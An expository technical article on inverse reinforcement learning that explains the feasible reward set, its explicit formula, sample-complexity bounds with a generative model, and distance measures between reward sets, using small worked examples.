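# How many samples it takes to estimate the feasible reward set in inverse reinforcement learning

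## Inferring rewards from behaviour and why the answer is a set

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from the behaviour of an agent who is already good at a task, the reward function that the agent may be optimising. This agent is called "the expert". A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an agent that optimises it acts to collect the largest total it can. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward function.

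Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two uses for inferring rewards from behaviour: teaching a machine a skill by demonstration, and finding out what a natural system optimises. A third use is transfer, because a reward function can stay valid when the environment changes and the old behaviour no longer works. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, tested this on a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the central cell. The obstacle pushed the agent back with probability 0.8 in the expert's grid and 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in the test grids. Copying the expert's actions worked when the probabilities matched and got worse the more they differed, while a reward inferred from the expert still led to an optimal policy.

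Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Since 2021, some theorists have therefore tried to estimate all of them at once, and have studied how many observations any algorithm needs to do that accurately.

### Decision processes without a reward

Most of the theory uses a finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP) without reward. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) defines this process by a finite set of S states, a finite set of A actions, a horizon H (the number of decisions in an episode) and a transition model p. An agent that takes action a in state s at stage h moves to state s′ with probability pₕ(s′ | s, a). The process is called time-inhomogeneous if these probabilities may differ between stages, and time-homogeneous if they stay the same.

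A policy π gives the probability πₕ(a | s) of each action in each state at each stage. A reward function r gives a number rₕ(s, a) between −1 and 1 for every combination of state, action and stage. Adding r to the process makes it an ordinary MDP, in which every policy has a value. The value Vₕ(s) is the total reward that an agent following π collects on average from stage h to the end, starting in s. The quantity Qₕ(s, a) is the same average for an agent who takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equations compute both, working backwards from the last stage:

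Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σₛ′ pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′)

Vₕ(s) = Σₐ πₕ(a | s) Qₕ(s, a)

with V equal to zero after stage H. The advantage of an action is Qₕ(s, a) − Vₕ(s), which is what the agent gains on average by taking a once instead of following π. A policy is optimal when no action has a positive advantage in any state at any stage.

Suppose a warehouse robot has three states (a junction, a charging dock and a corridor), two actions (left and right) and two stages. The robot starts at the junction. Left leads to the dock with probability 0.8 and right leads there with probability 0.5; otherwise the robot ends up in the corridor. Neither action moves it from the dock or the corridor. The reward is 1 for being at the dock at stage 2 and 0 for everything else. At stage 2 the dock has value 1 and the corridor has value 0, so at the junction Q₁ is 0.8 for left and 0.5 for right. A robot that always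 turns left has value 0.8 at the junction, and turning right there has an advantage of −0.3. The two actions are equally good everywhere else, so always turning left is optimal.

### Why more data cannot single out the reward

An IRL problem consists of an MDP without reward and the expert's policy, written πᴱ. A solution is any reward function that makes πᴱ optimal. Even if an observer watched the expert forever and so knew πᴱ and the transition probabilities exactly, the reward that is zero everywhere would still be a solution, because it gives every action an advantage of zero and makes every policy optimal. Any other constant reward would also be a solution. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that many earlier papers use this example to show that the problem is ill-posed.

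Ruling out constant rewards does not help much. Let ℓ and ρ be the robot's rewards for turning left and right at the junction at stage 1, and let d and c be its rewards for being at the dock or in the corridor at stage 2. With all other rewards at zero, turning left is optimal exactly when

(ℓ − ρ) + 0.3 (d − c) ≥ 0.

The reward in the example had d = 1 and the rest zero. Setting ℓ = 1 and the rest to zero also satisfies the inequality, and then the robot is rewarded for turning left whether or not it reaches the dock. The inequality also holds with ℓ = 1, d = −1 and the rest zero. Reaching the dock is then penalised, but left is still the better turn because 1 − 0.3 is positive. Left is the better turn under all three rewards on the present floor plan, but the better turn can depend on the reward on another. If someone rearranged the warehouse so that right led to the dock more often than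 left, turning right would be better under the first reward, and turning left would still be better under the second.

Two parts of the inequality come from data. The expert's choice determines its direction, and the transition probabilities determine the coefficient 0.3. An observer who knows both perfectly can still exclude only half of the possible values of (ℓ, ρ, d, c), and the remaining half includes some rewards that make the dock desirable and others that make it undesirable.

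Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue in all their algorithms. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the observation back to Russell in 1998, and show that the degeneracy goes away if the expert's behaviour follows a particular random pattern (entropy regularisation) and the observer sees the expert in sufficiently different environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) also use demonstrations from several environments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choosing the environments carefully because demonstrations are expensive. Often, though, the observer has demonstrations from only one expert in one environment.

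### Choosing one reward

For about twenty years most IRL algorithms dealt with the ambiguity by adding a criterion that picks one reward. Ng and Russell first characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, the condition is a list of linear inequalities, as Alexander (2018) explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, so a linear program can find the best reward under a chosen criterion. Ng and Russell preferred a reward that makes the expert's action better than the next best one by the largest possible margin, within a limit on the reward's size. They also added a penalty on large rewards, which tends to leave most states with zero reward.

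On the robot, this heuristic without the penalty gives ℓ = 1, ρ = −1, d = 1 and c = −1, the values that make the left side of the inequality largest. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of reward, ℓ and ρ stay the same but d and c drop to zero, because a unit of reward at the dock widens the gap between left and right by only 0.3, which is less than the penalty. Whether the dock matters therefore depends on the penalty, even though the data are the same.

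Maximum margin planning (Ratliff and colleagues, 2006) also chooses a reward that leaves a wide gap between the expert and the alternatives. Maximum entropy IRL (Ziebart and colleagues, 2008) finds the most random pattern of behaviour that still reproduces the expert's average features, and takes the reward that goes with it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and aims only for a policy that performs about as well as the expert's, even if the true reward is never recovered. Such a policy is enough for imitation, but an observer cannot learn from it what the expert wants or would do somewhere else.

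### Estimating every compatible reward

In 2021, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues proposed to postpone choosing a single reward and estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which πᴱ is optimal. In the finite-horizon version, the set contains every r with values between −1 and 1 that gives no action a positive advantage over πᴱ in any state at any stage. These rewards also have an explicit formula. Ng and Russell had already described the set, but they used it as a list of constraints for finding a single reward, and most early algorithms also took the transition probabilities as known. The 2021 paper made the set itself the target of estimation, with both p and πᴱ unknown.

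The main argument for estimating the whole feasible set is that it separates two sources of error. An algorithm that returns one reward may do badly because its data are poor, or because its criterion prefers the wrong reward even when the data are perfect. When it does badly, it is hard to tell which is the cause, and the amount of data it needs depends partly on its criterion. According to Metelli and colleagues (2021), earlier theoretical work avoided the problem by assuming that only one reward was possible. The zero reward is enough to refute that assumption unless something rules it out. The feasible set depends only on p and πᴱ, so the accuracy of an estimate of it doesn't depend on the criterion someone later uses to choose a reward.

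In the same paper, Metelli and colleagues used 200 randomly generated MDPs to test one sampling method with four ways of picking a reward from the estimated set: the widest gap between actions, maximum entropy, the linear method of Abbeel and Ng, and a random draw. Even the random draw improved as samples accumulated, so better data helped without any sensible criterion for picking the reward. But its error was harder to bring close to zero than that of the other three, which suggests that the choice of reward still matters when it is postponed until after the set is estimated.

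A drawback of this approach is that the feasible set is a continuum, so its members can't all be listed. For the robot, even with most rewards fixed at zero, the set is half of a four-dimensional cube. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives such implementation difficulties as one reason to look for a different target. An algorithm can instead return estimates of p and πᴱ, which together define an estimated set. A candidate reward belongs to this set if it gives no positive advantages under the estimated probabilities, so the zero reward always belongs.

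Anyone who wants to train an agent must still pick a reward from the estimated set. If that set is accurate, some truly feasible reward is guaranteed to be close to the one picked, but it is not guaranteed to be the reward that the same criterion would have picked from the true set. Metelli and colleagues (2023) list the relation between the two guarantees as an open question.

### What it means to count samples

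The simplest setting for studying how much data the set requires gives the learner a generative model, an oracle it can query at any state, action and stage. The oracle returns a next state drawn from pₕ(· | s, a) and an action drawn from the expert's policy in the queried state at that stage. A good simulator can supply the next state, but the action has to come from an expert who is willing to act in any state on request. This strong assumption removes the problem of reaching remote states. A learner with a forward model must also deal with that problem, because it can only play whole episodes from the initial state.

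An algorithm in this setting consists of a rule for choosing the next query and a rule for stopping. Its sample complexity is the number of queries it makes before it stops. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, on every problem in the class, its estimated set is within Hausdorff distance ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between a reward in either set and the nearest reward in the other. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this means that, with probability at least 99%, every feasible reward has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most 0.1 at every state, action and stage, and vice versa.

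The minimax sample complexity is the number of samples that the best algorithm needs on the hardest problem in the class. An upper bound requires a proof that one particular algorithm meets the PAC standard within a certain number of samples on every problem in the class. A lower bound requires a proof that, for every (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm, there is some problem on which that algorithm needs at least a certain number of samples on average. The bounds match when they grow in the same way with S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ, usually up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can then improve the worst-case rate by more than those factors, although one may still do much better on easy problems.

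The 2021 paper had upper bounds only, and it ended by asking whether its bound was tight and whether IRL is inherently harder than reinforcement learning. For the finite-horizon problem with a generative model, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli supplied the missing half two years later: in the time-inhomogeneous case, estimating the feasible reward set takes on the order of

H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S)

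samples, up to logarithmic factors. Their main proofs take the expert's policy as known, so the formula measures the cost of learning how the environment behaves.

Halving the permitted error ε quadruples the number of samples needed. Increasing the confidence has a smaller effect. With ten states, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the number by about a third. When S is the larger term in the bracket, the total grows as H³S²A/ε². The transition model has HS²A probabilities, so this is about H²/ε² samples per probability.

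The upper and lower bounds match in how they grow, but they give little information about the actual number of samples. For ten states, four actions, a horizon of 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound with its constants included is roughly 134,000 samples, and the upper bound is tens of billions.

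## The exact form of the feasible reward set

The feasible reward set can be described implicitly, by a condition that a reward must satisfy to belong to the set, or explicitly, by a formula that generates every reward in the set. Proofs about sample complexity mostly use the explicit form because it shows exactly where the transition probabilities and the expert's policy appear.

### A system of linear inequalities

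The implicit form is the definition already given, under which no action has a positive advantage over the expert's policy πᴱ:

Qₕ(s, a) − Vₕ(s) ≤ 0 for every state s, action a and stage h,

Here Q and V are the values of πᴱ under r, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality in r. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write Vₕ(s) as a sum over all states, actions and stages from h onwards, with each reward multiplied by the probability that the expert collects it after starting in s. Those probabilities depend on p and πᴱ but not on r, so V is linear in r, and so are Q and the difference between them.

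A reward function consists of SAH numbers, so it is a point in SAH-dimensional space. The limits of −1 and 1 confine it to a cube, and each inequality cuts away the part of the cube on one side of a flat boundary. The remaining set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. With ten states, four actions and a horizon of 20, the cube has 800 dimensions. If the expert is deterministic, 600 inequalities cut the cube, one for each action the expert doesn't take in each state at each step. The expert's own action always has an advantage of zero, so its inequality excludes nothing.

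The set is convex, so the average of two feasible rewards is feasible. Shrinking a feasible reward towards zero also keeps it feasible. One backward pass through the Bellman equations is enough to test a candidate, since it gives all the advantages in about HS²A steps.

The set is usually a tiny part of the cube, even though it contains very different rewards. Every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so the feasible sets of all the deterministic policies together cover the cube, and they overlap only where actions tie. There are Aˢᴴ such policies, so in the problem with 800 dimensions the average set fills 1/4²⁰⁰ of the cube. But the sets differ in size. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example with two states, two actions, no final stage, and rewards discounted by a factor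 γ per step. As γ approaches 1, the feasible set of one of the four deterministic policies fills a sixth of the cube instead of a quarter. Anyone who treats all rewards in the cube as equally likely is therefore also assuming that experts demonstrate some policies more often than others.

### A formula for every feasible reward

The explicit form follows from the inequalities in two steps. By the definition of V, the advantages of the expert's actions in any state average to zero when each is weighted by how often the expert plays it. If no advantage is positive, none of the actions that the expert plays can have a negative one, because the average would then be below zero. So every action that the expert plays has an advantage of exactly zero, and every other action has an advantage of zero or less. Let Aₕ(s, a) ≥ 0 be the amount by which an unused action falls short. (With a subscript and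 arguments, A is this shortfall and not the number of actions.) Then

Qₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − Aₕ(s, a) · 1{πᴱₕ(a | s) = 0},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the expert never plays a in s at stage h, and 0 otherwise. The Bellman equation also gives Q as the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives

rₕ(s, a) = −Aₕ(s, a) · 1{πᴱₕ(a | s) = 0} + Vₕ(s) − Σₛ′ pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′),

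with V equal to zero after stage H.

Conversely, any numbers for V and any non-negative numbers for A give a feasible r through the formula, as long as r stays between −1 and 1. At the last stage the sum vanishes, so each action that the expert plays earns V_H(s), which makes V_H the expert's true value there. The same argument works for each earlier stage, going backward from H − 1, so V is the expert's value function. No action has a positive advantage, so the expert's policy is optimal under r.

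Lindner and colleagues (2022) proved this result for finite horizons, extending the 2021 formula for discounted problems, and Metelli and colleagues (2023) restated it as the basis of their bounds. The plus sign in front of the sum in the 2022 lemma is a misprint, since the proof starts from the Bellman equation with the correct minus sign.

For a deterministic expert, V has HS free values and the function A has HS(A − 1), for a total of HSA, the number of values in a reward function. The formula is therefore a change of coordinates, in which each feasible reward corresponds to exactly one choice of V and A. The inequalities of the implicit form all reduce to A ≥ 0.

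### What the two terms do

The first term penalizes actions that the expert never uses. If every penalty is positive and the expert is deterministic, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. If every penalty is zero, all policies are equally good.

Lindner and colleagues call the remaining terms, Vₕ(s) minus the average of Vₕ₊₁(s′), reward shaping by the value function. Over an episode, the value subtracted at each step cancels on average with the value added at the next, leaving only V₁ at the initial state, whatever policy the agent follows. So the expected total reward of any policy is V₁ at the initial state minus the penalties that the policy incurs on average. The expert incurs no penalties, so no policy can have a higher expected total reward than the expert's.

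Some familiar rewards correspond to simple choices of V and A. Setting both to zero gives the zero reward. A constant reward c has zero penalties and Vₕ(s) = c(H − h + 1). Setting V to zero and every penalty to 1 gives a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, which is feasible for any transition probabilities. This last reward only encodes the expert's policy and carries no information about which states the expert wants to reach.

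The shaping terms cancel only under the transition probabilities used in the formula. In an environment with different probabilities, they no longer add up to the same total for every policy, so V can affect which policy is best. This is why the warehouse robot's rewards led to the same best policy on the original floor plan but could lead to different ones on another. The demonstrations show which actions may carry a penalty, but they don't determine the size of the penalties or the values in V.

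The limits on r restrict V and A somewhat. An agent at stage h has H − h + 1 decisions left, each with a reward between −1 and 1, so Vₕ(s) lies between −(H − h + 1) and H − h + 1. Qₕ(s, a) lies in the same range, so the gap between them, Aₕ(s, a), is at most 2(H − h + 1). Metelli and colleagues (2023) give H − h + 1 as the limit for A as well, but that is too small. If there is only one decision, and the reward is 1 for the expert's action and −1 for the alternative, then A is 2, which exceeds their limit of 1. Their limit would be right for rewards between 0 and 1. The slip changes at most a constant in their results, and it has no effect where they take the expert's policy as known.

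V and A can stay within these limits and still give a reward outside the range from −1 to 1. With a horizon of 2, for example, the limits allow V₁ = 2 and V₂ = −1 in every state, which together give a reward of 3 for the expert's actions at the first stage. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, accept these larger rewards and estimate the map from V and A to r, which they call the reward mapping.

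### An example with two actions

Suppose an episode has two stages and starts in state s₀, where the expert plays a₀. This action leads to state s₊ with probability 0.6 and to s₋ otherwise. The alternative, a₁, leads to each with probability 0.5. Only one action is available in s₊ and in s₋, so the value of each at stage 2 is simply its reward. At the first stage,

Q₁(s₀, a₀) = r₁(a₀) + 0.6 r₂(s₊) + 0.4 r₂(s₋)

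Q₁(s₀, a₁) = r₁(a₁) + 0.5 r₂(s₊) + 0.5 r₂(s₋).

The expert's choice is optimal when the first quantity is at least as large as the second. This gives the robot's inequality again, with 0.1 in place of 0.3:

r₁(a₀) − r₁(a₁) ≥ −0.1 · (r₂(s₊) − r₂(s₋)).

The table applies this condition to six rewards. The margin is Q₁(s₀, a₀) − Q₁(s₀, a₁), and a reward is in the set when its margin is zero or more.

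| r₁(a₀) | r₁(a₁) | r₂(s₊) | r₂(s₋) | Margin | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Yes, on the boundary |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | No |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The explicit form gives the same answers. For the reward in the top row, V₂ is 1 at s₊ and −1 at s₋, V₁(s₀) is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the penalty on a₁ is 0.2. The formula gives r₁(a₁) = −0.2 + 0.2 − 0 = 0, which is correct. The reward in the third row would need a penalty of −0.1, but penalties in the formula cannot be negative.

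The right side of the condition lies between −0.2 and 0.2 because rewards lie between −1 and 1. If r₁(a₀) exceeds r₁(a₁) by more than 0.2, the reward is in the set no matter how good or bad s₊ and s₋ are. If r₁(a₀) is lower by more than 0.2, the reward is outside the set. The outcomes at stage 2 matter only when r₁(a₀) and r₁(a₁) differ by 0.2 or less, so watching this expert reveals very little about whether s₊ is better than s₋.

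### What an observer needs to know about the expert

The explicit form contains only two unknown quantities, the transition probabilities and the indicator that marks the actions the expert never plays. How often the expert plays the other actions makes no difference because, as Metelli and colleagues (2023) note, an optimal expert gives an action a non-zero probability, however small, only if the action is optimal.

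Suppose the expert in the example plays a₁ one time in a thousand. Then a₁ must be exactly as good as a₀, and the condition becomes an equation:

r₁(a₀) − r₁(a₁) = −0.1 · (r₂(s₊) − r₂(s₋)).

The set shrinks from a four-dimensional region to a three-dimensional slice, and an expert who plays a₁ half the time produces the same slice. The expert's policy therefore affects the set only through which actions have positive probability. This is a problem for an observer with finite data, who needs about a thousand queries on average to see an action that the expert takes once in a thousand times. If the observer knows that the expert is deterministic, one query in each state at each stage reveals every action the expert takes.

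The feasible set does not depend on these frequencies because the expert is assumed to be exactly optimal. Lazzati and Metelli compare this assumption with a model in which the expert also values randomness, with a weight λ. In that model, the penalty term becomes λ log π(a | s), so the frequencies determine every advantage and only V remains free.

### Optimal everywhere or optimal from the start

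The definition so far requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state at every stage, including states the expert never reaches. Zhao and colleagues point out that this requirement is common in IRL but stronger than the standard meaning of an optimal policy. In *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli require only that the expert's expected total reward from the initial state equal the highest that any policy can achieve. They use this weaker requirement again in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024).

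Every reward that makes the expert optimal everywhere also makes the expert optimal from the start, so the set given by the weaker requirement contains the other. The two sets are the same when the expert has some chance of visiting every state at every stage.

Adding a third action a₂ to the example shows what the weaker requirement does not constrain. This action always leads from s₀ to a side room with two actions, b₀ and b₁. The expert never goes there, but would play b₀ if it did. Suppose the rewards for a₀, a₁ and a₂ are zero, with 1 at s₊ and −1 at s₋, so that the expert's expected total is 0.2. If b₀ gives a reward of 0 and b₁ gives 0.1, the expert is optimal from the start, because the side room yields at most 0.1, but it is not optimal everywhere, because b₁ is better than b₀. If b₁ gives 0.5 instead, the expert should have gone to the side room, so the reward is in neither set.

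So the weaker requirement leaves open which action is best in an unvisited state, but it still limits how valuable that state can be if an agent can reach it by departing from the expert's path. Lazzati and colleagues prove more generally that, at every state the expert visits, the expert's action must be at least as good as any alternative, even if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

The explicit form needs one change to cover this larger set. The penalty may now apply to any action in a state the expert never visits at that stage, including the action the expert would have chosen there. In such states V is only an upper limit on what an agent can earn, and it may exceed the expert's own value.

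In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use linear programming duality to derive an equivalent description for discounted problems, and later relax it to cover imperfect experts. They represent each policy by how often it visits each state and action. These frequencies also form a polytope. The expert is one point in it, and a reward is feasible if no other point earns more. They consider only non-negative rewards that sum to one, which excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant reward.

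The better requirement depends on the data and the purpose. Requiring the expert to be optimal in every state suits a learner with a generative model, and the bounds of Metelli and colleagues (2023) are for that version. Recorded episodes contain no expert actions from states that the expert never visits. Lazzati and colleagues argue that those actions are also unnecessary if the aim is to train an agent that starts where the expert started. This argument is weaker when the reward has to transfer to a new environment, because the agent may reach states where the larger set leaves the choice of action open.

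## Measuring the distance between two reward sets

The PAC standard requires the estimated set to be within Hausdorff distance ε of the true set. Metelli and colleagues (2023) define this distance using a distance between individual rewards, so its meaning depends on how one compares two rewards.

### Missed rewards and spurious rewards

Let R be the true feasible set, R̂ the estimated one, and d(r, r̂) some measure of how much two rewards differ. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of two gaps:

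- The missed-reward gap: for each r in R, find the closest r̂ in R̂, and take the largest of these distances.
- The spurious-reward gap: for each r̂ in R̂, find the closest r in R, and take the largest of these distances.

If the missed-reward gap is large, the expert may be optimising a reward unlike any in the estimated set. If the spurious-reward gap is large, someone who picks a reward from the estimated set may pick one unlike any feasible reward. Lindner and colleagues compare keeping the first gap small to recall and keeping the second small to precision, the usual scores for search engines and classifiers.

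An algorithm can make either gap zero without any data if it ignores the other. It can return the whole cube of rewards between −1 and 1, which includes every feasible reward, or only the zero reward, which is always feasible. If d is the largest difference between corresponding entries, both estimates are at distance 1 from the true set in the two-action example. No estimated feasible set can be further than 1 from the true set, because the zero reward belongs to both sets and every reward in the cube is within 1 of it. A learner can therefore achieve a distance of 1 without any data.

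Measuring the distance in one direction is sometimes enough. Kim and colleagues, who learn from several imperfect demonstrators, assume that the error level declared for each demonstrator is never low enough to exclude a target reward. Under this assumption the estimate misses no target rewards, so they use a one-sided Hausdorff distance that measures only spurious rewards.

### The distance in the two-action example

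Suppose the learner in the two-action example estimates that the expert's action a₀ leads to s₊ with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6. The action then appears to have the same consequences as the alternative a₁, and the estimated set contains the rewards with

r₁(a₀) − r₁(a₁) ≥ 0,

while the true condition is

r₁(a₀) − r₁(a₁) ≥ −0.1 · (r₂(s₊) − r₂(s₋)).

The missed rewards are those under which a₀ has a lower immediate reward than a₁ but makes up for it by reaching s₊ more often. The worst case is r₂(s₊) = 1 and r₂(s₋) = −1, where r₁(a₀) can be 0.2 below r₁(a₁). Raising r₁(a₀) by 0.1 and lowering r₁(a₁) by 0.1 brings such a reward into the estimated set, and no smaller change does, so the missed-reward gap is 0.1.

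The spurious rewards are at the opposite extreme, with r₂(s₊) = −1, r₂(s₋) = 1 and equal first-stage rewards. They satisfy the estimated condition, but a₁ is actually better by 0.2. If both first-stage rewards are 0, changing all four numbers by 1/11 is enough to make a₀ optimal. But if both are 1, r₁(a₀) cannot increase. Changing the other three numbers by t improves a₀'s margin by t + 0.2t, which reaches 0.2 only at t = 1/6. The spurious-reward gap is therefore about 0.167, which is the Hausdorff distance. Checking only for missed rewards would have given 0.1.

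### Three ways to compare two rewards

The result depends on the choice of d, and Metelli and colleagues (2023) consider three. The simplest, used in the example, is the reward distance:

max over s, a, h of |rₕ(s, a) − r̂ₕ(s, a)|.

The Q-value distance compares what the two rewards imply about good behaviour. Let Q⋆ₕ(s, a; r) be the expected total reward for taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, when the reward is r. The distance is

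max over s, a, h of |Q⋆ₕ(s, a; r) − Q⋆ₕ(s, a; r̂)|,

with both values computed under the true transition probabilities.

The policy loss measures what an agent sacrifices if it trains on r̂ when the real reward is r. If π̂ is a policy that is optimal for r̂, and V⋆ is the value of an optimal policy, the loss is

max over s, h of V⋆ₕ(s; r) − V^π̂ₕ(s; r).

When several policies are optimal for r̂, the definition uses the one that does worst under r. Unlike the other two distances, the policy loss is not symmetric, because the agent is trained on one reward and evaluated on the other.

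All three take a maximum over every state, which suits a learner with a generative model. Zhao and colleagues point out that a learner that can only play episodes cannot guarantee a small maximum, because it may never reach some states, so they average over the states that a policy visits.

### How the distances are related

Metelli and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ by at most ε in every entry, their Q-value distance is at most Hε and their policy loss is at most 2Hε. They also prove that if the Q-value distance is ε, the policy loss is at most 2Hε.

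For the Q-values, let π be an optimal policy for r. It may not be optimal for r̂, so its value under r̂ is at most Q⋆(r̂). Therefore

Q⋆(r) − Q⋆(r̂) ≤ Q^π(r) − Q^π(r̂).

The right side compares the same policy under two rewards. The policy visits each state with the same probability under both, so the difference is the expected sum of at most H reward differences. Each is no larger than ε, so the total is at most Hε. Swapping r and r̂ gives the same bound in the other direction.

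The policy loss takes one more step. Let π be optimal for r and π̂ optimal for r̂. Then V^π(r) − V^π̂(r) is the sum of three differences:

[V^π(r) − V^π(r̂)] + [V^π(r̂) − V^π̂(r̂)] + [V^π̂(r̂) − V^π̂(r)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative because π̂ is optimal for r̂. Each of the other two is the difference in one policy's value under two rewards and is at most Hε, so the sum is at most 2Hε.

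A bound on the error in Q-values also bounds the policy loss. If every Q-value is off by at most ε, the action that looks best under r̂ can be worse than the best action by at most 2ε, because its estimated value may be ε too high and the best action's may be ε too low. An agent makes at most H decisions, so it loses at most 2Hε. Applying this bound after the bound on Q-values would give 2H²ε, which is why the direct proof for the policy loss is useful.

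These inequalities hold for every pair of rewards, so they also hold for the Hausdorff distances built from them. They cannot be improved for individual pairs. Adding ε to every entry of a reward changes the Q-values at the first stage by exactly Hε. For the policy loss, suppose the first action commits the agent to one of two paths, and r gives a reward of ε per stage on one path and −ε per stage on the other. If r̂ is zero everywhere, an agent trained on it may take the −ε path and lose 2Hε.

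In the reverse direction, if the Q-values of two rewards differ by at most ε, the rewards differ by at most 2ε. This follows from the Bellman equation, which writes a reward as a Q-value at one stage minus an average of optimal values at the next. Each of these terms differs by at most ε. The policy loss gives no such bound, because multiplying a reward by 0.01 changes its entries a great deal but leaves its optimal policies the same.

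In the example with 0.5 in place of 0.6, the gaps are as follows.

| Distance between rewards | Missed-reward gap | Spurious-reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward distance | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| Q-value distance | 0.091 | 0.133 |
| Policy loss | 0 | 0 |

### What a user who wants a good policy gets

With a horizon of 20, an accuracy of ε = 0.1 in the reward distance limits the policy loss to 4, where total rewards range from −20 to 20. Lowering that limit to 0.1 requires an accuracy of 0.0025, which takes 1,600 times as many samples because the number of samples grows as 1/ε². In general, using the reward distance to bound the policy loss replaces the factor H³ in the sample complexity with a multiple of H⁵.

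Even then, the limit holds only for an agent trained on an estimated reward close to the expert's real one, and the user doesn't know which reward that is. An agent trained on the zero reward, for example, may behave in any way.

The policy loss is a weak way to compare reward sets, as the zeros in the table suggest, even though it seems to be the distance such a user should care about. Suppose the learner knows the expert's policy and nothing about the environment. Its estimated set still contains the reward that gives 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. An agent trained on that reward takes only actions the expert takes, so it loses nothing under any feasible reward, and the missed-reward gap is zero. The spurious-reward gap is also zero, because the true set contains the zero reward, under which no policy can lose anything. The learner therefore gets a perfect score by copying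 the expert, without querying the environment.

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for the measure that Lindner and colleagues use, which also compares policies. This measure is zero whenever the learner has the right expert policy, however wrong the learner's transition probabilities are.

Metelli and colleagues (2021) check for spurious rewards differently, by taking a policy that is optimal for the feasible reward and evaluating it under the estimated one. The zero reward is then a poor match for most estimated rewards, because every policy is optimal for it, including policies that do very badly under the estimated reward. In the two-action example, this version gives a gap of 0.2, because a₀ is optimal for every feasible reward but a₁ is better by 0.2 under the spurious reward with r₂(s₊) = −1 and r₂(s₋) = 1.

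The reward distance is harder to satisfy by copying, since a match has to agree in every entry. It is also more useful for transfer, because rewards that are close in every entry lead to similar performance in any environment with the same states, actions and horizon. The proofs of the limits Hε and 2Hε require only that both rewards are evaluated in the same environment, which need not be the one where the expert acted. The 2021 paper measures Q-values directly in the new environment. It considers discounted problems, where the factor for going from Q-values to policy loss is 2/(1 − γ′) and γ′ is the new environment's discount factor. The term 1/(1 − γ′) corresponds to the horizon.

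Metelli and colleagues (2023) prove their lower bound only for the reward distance and leave the other two distances to future work. The reverse bound above gives a partial answer for Q-values. An algorithm with accuracy ε in Q-values has accuracy 2ε in rewards, so it needs at least a quarter as many samples as the lower bound requires for rewards at accuracy ε. This lower bound for Q-values grows as H³, whereas the upper bound obtained through the reward distance grows as H⁵. For the policy loss, no lower bound on learning the environment is possible when the expert's policy is known, because copying that policy already gives a distance of zero. A meaningful bound would need a stricter definition or an expert whose policy is unknown.

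### The older comparison of two reference rewards

Metelli and colleagues (2023) describe the index used in the papers from 2021 and 2022, which starts from a reference pair of rewards instead of taking the worst case over both sets. One reward, r̄, comes from the true set and could be the one the expert is optimising. The other, ř, comes from the estimated set and could be the one an IRL algorithm returns. The index is the larger of the distance from r̄ to the nearest reward in the estimated set and the distance from ř to the nearest reward in the true set.

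The Hausdorff distance is the largest value of this index over all pairs, so a small Hausdorff distance guarantees a small index, but not the reverse. In the two-action example, let both references be the reward with r₁(a₀) = 1 and zeros elsewhere. This reward belongs to both sets, so the index is zero even though the Hausdorff distance is 0.167.

The 2021 guarantee covers any pair of rewards chosen in advance, so the data only have to be good enough for that pair. A guarantee in Hausdorff distance requires the same data to be good enough for every reward at once, including the one most affected by errors in the data.

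Suppose an action leads to 100 states with equal probability, and the learner queries it 10,000 times. The formula for feasible rewards contains the average of V over the next states. If V is fixed in advance, with value 1 in half of the states and −1 in the rest, the error in the estimated average is typically about 0.01, because overestimates and underestimates of the probabilities mostly cancel. If V is chosen after the data arrive, with value 1 wherever the estimated probability is too high and −1 wherever it is too low, the errors add up instead. Each probability is off by about 0.0008, so the total error over 100 states is about 0.08. Reducing this to 0.01 takes roughly 64 times as many samples, and this factor grows in proportion to the number of next states.

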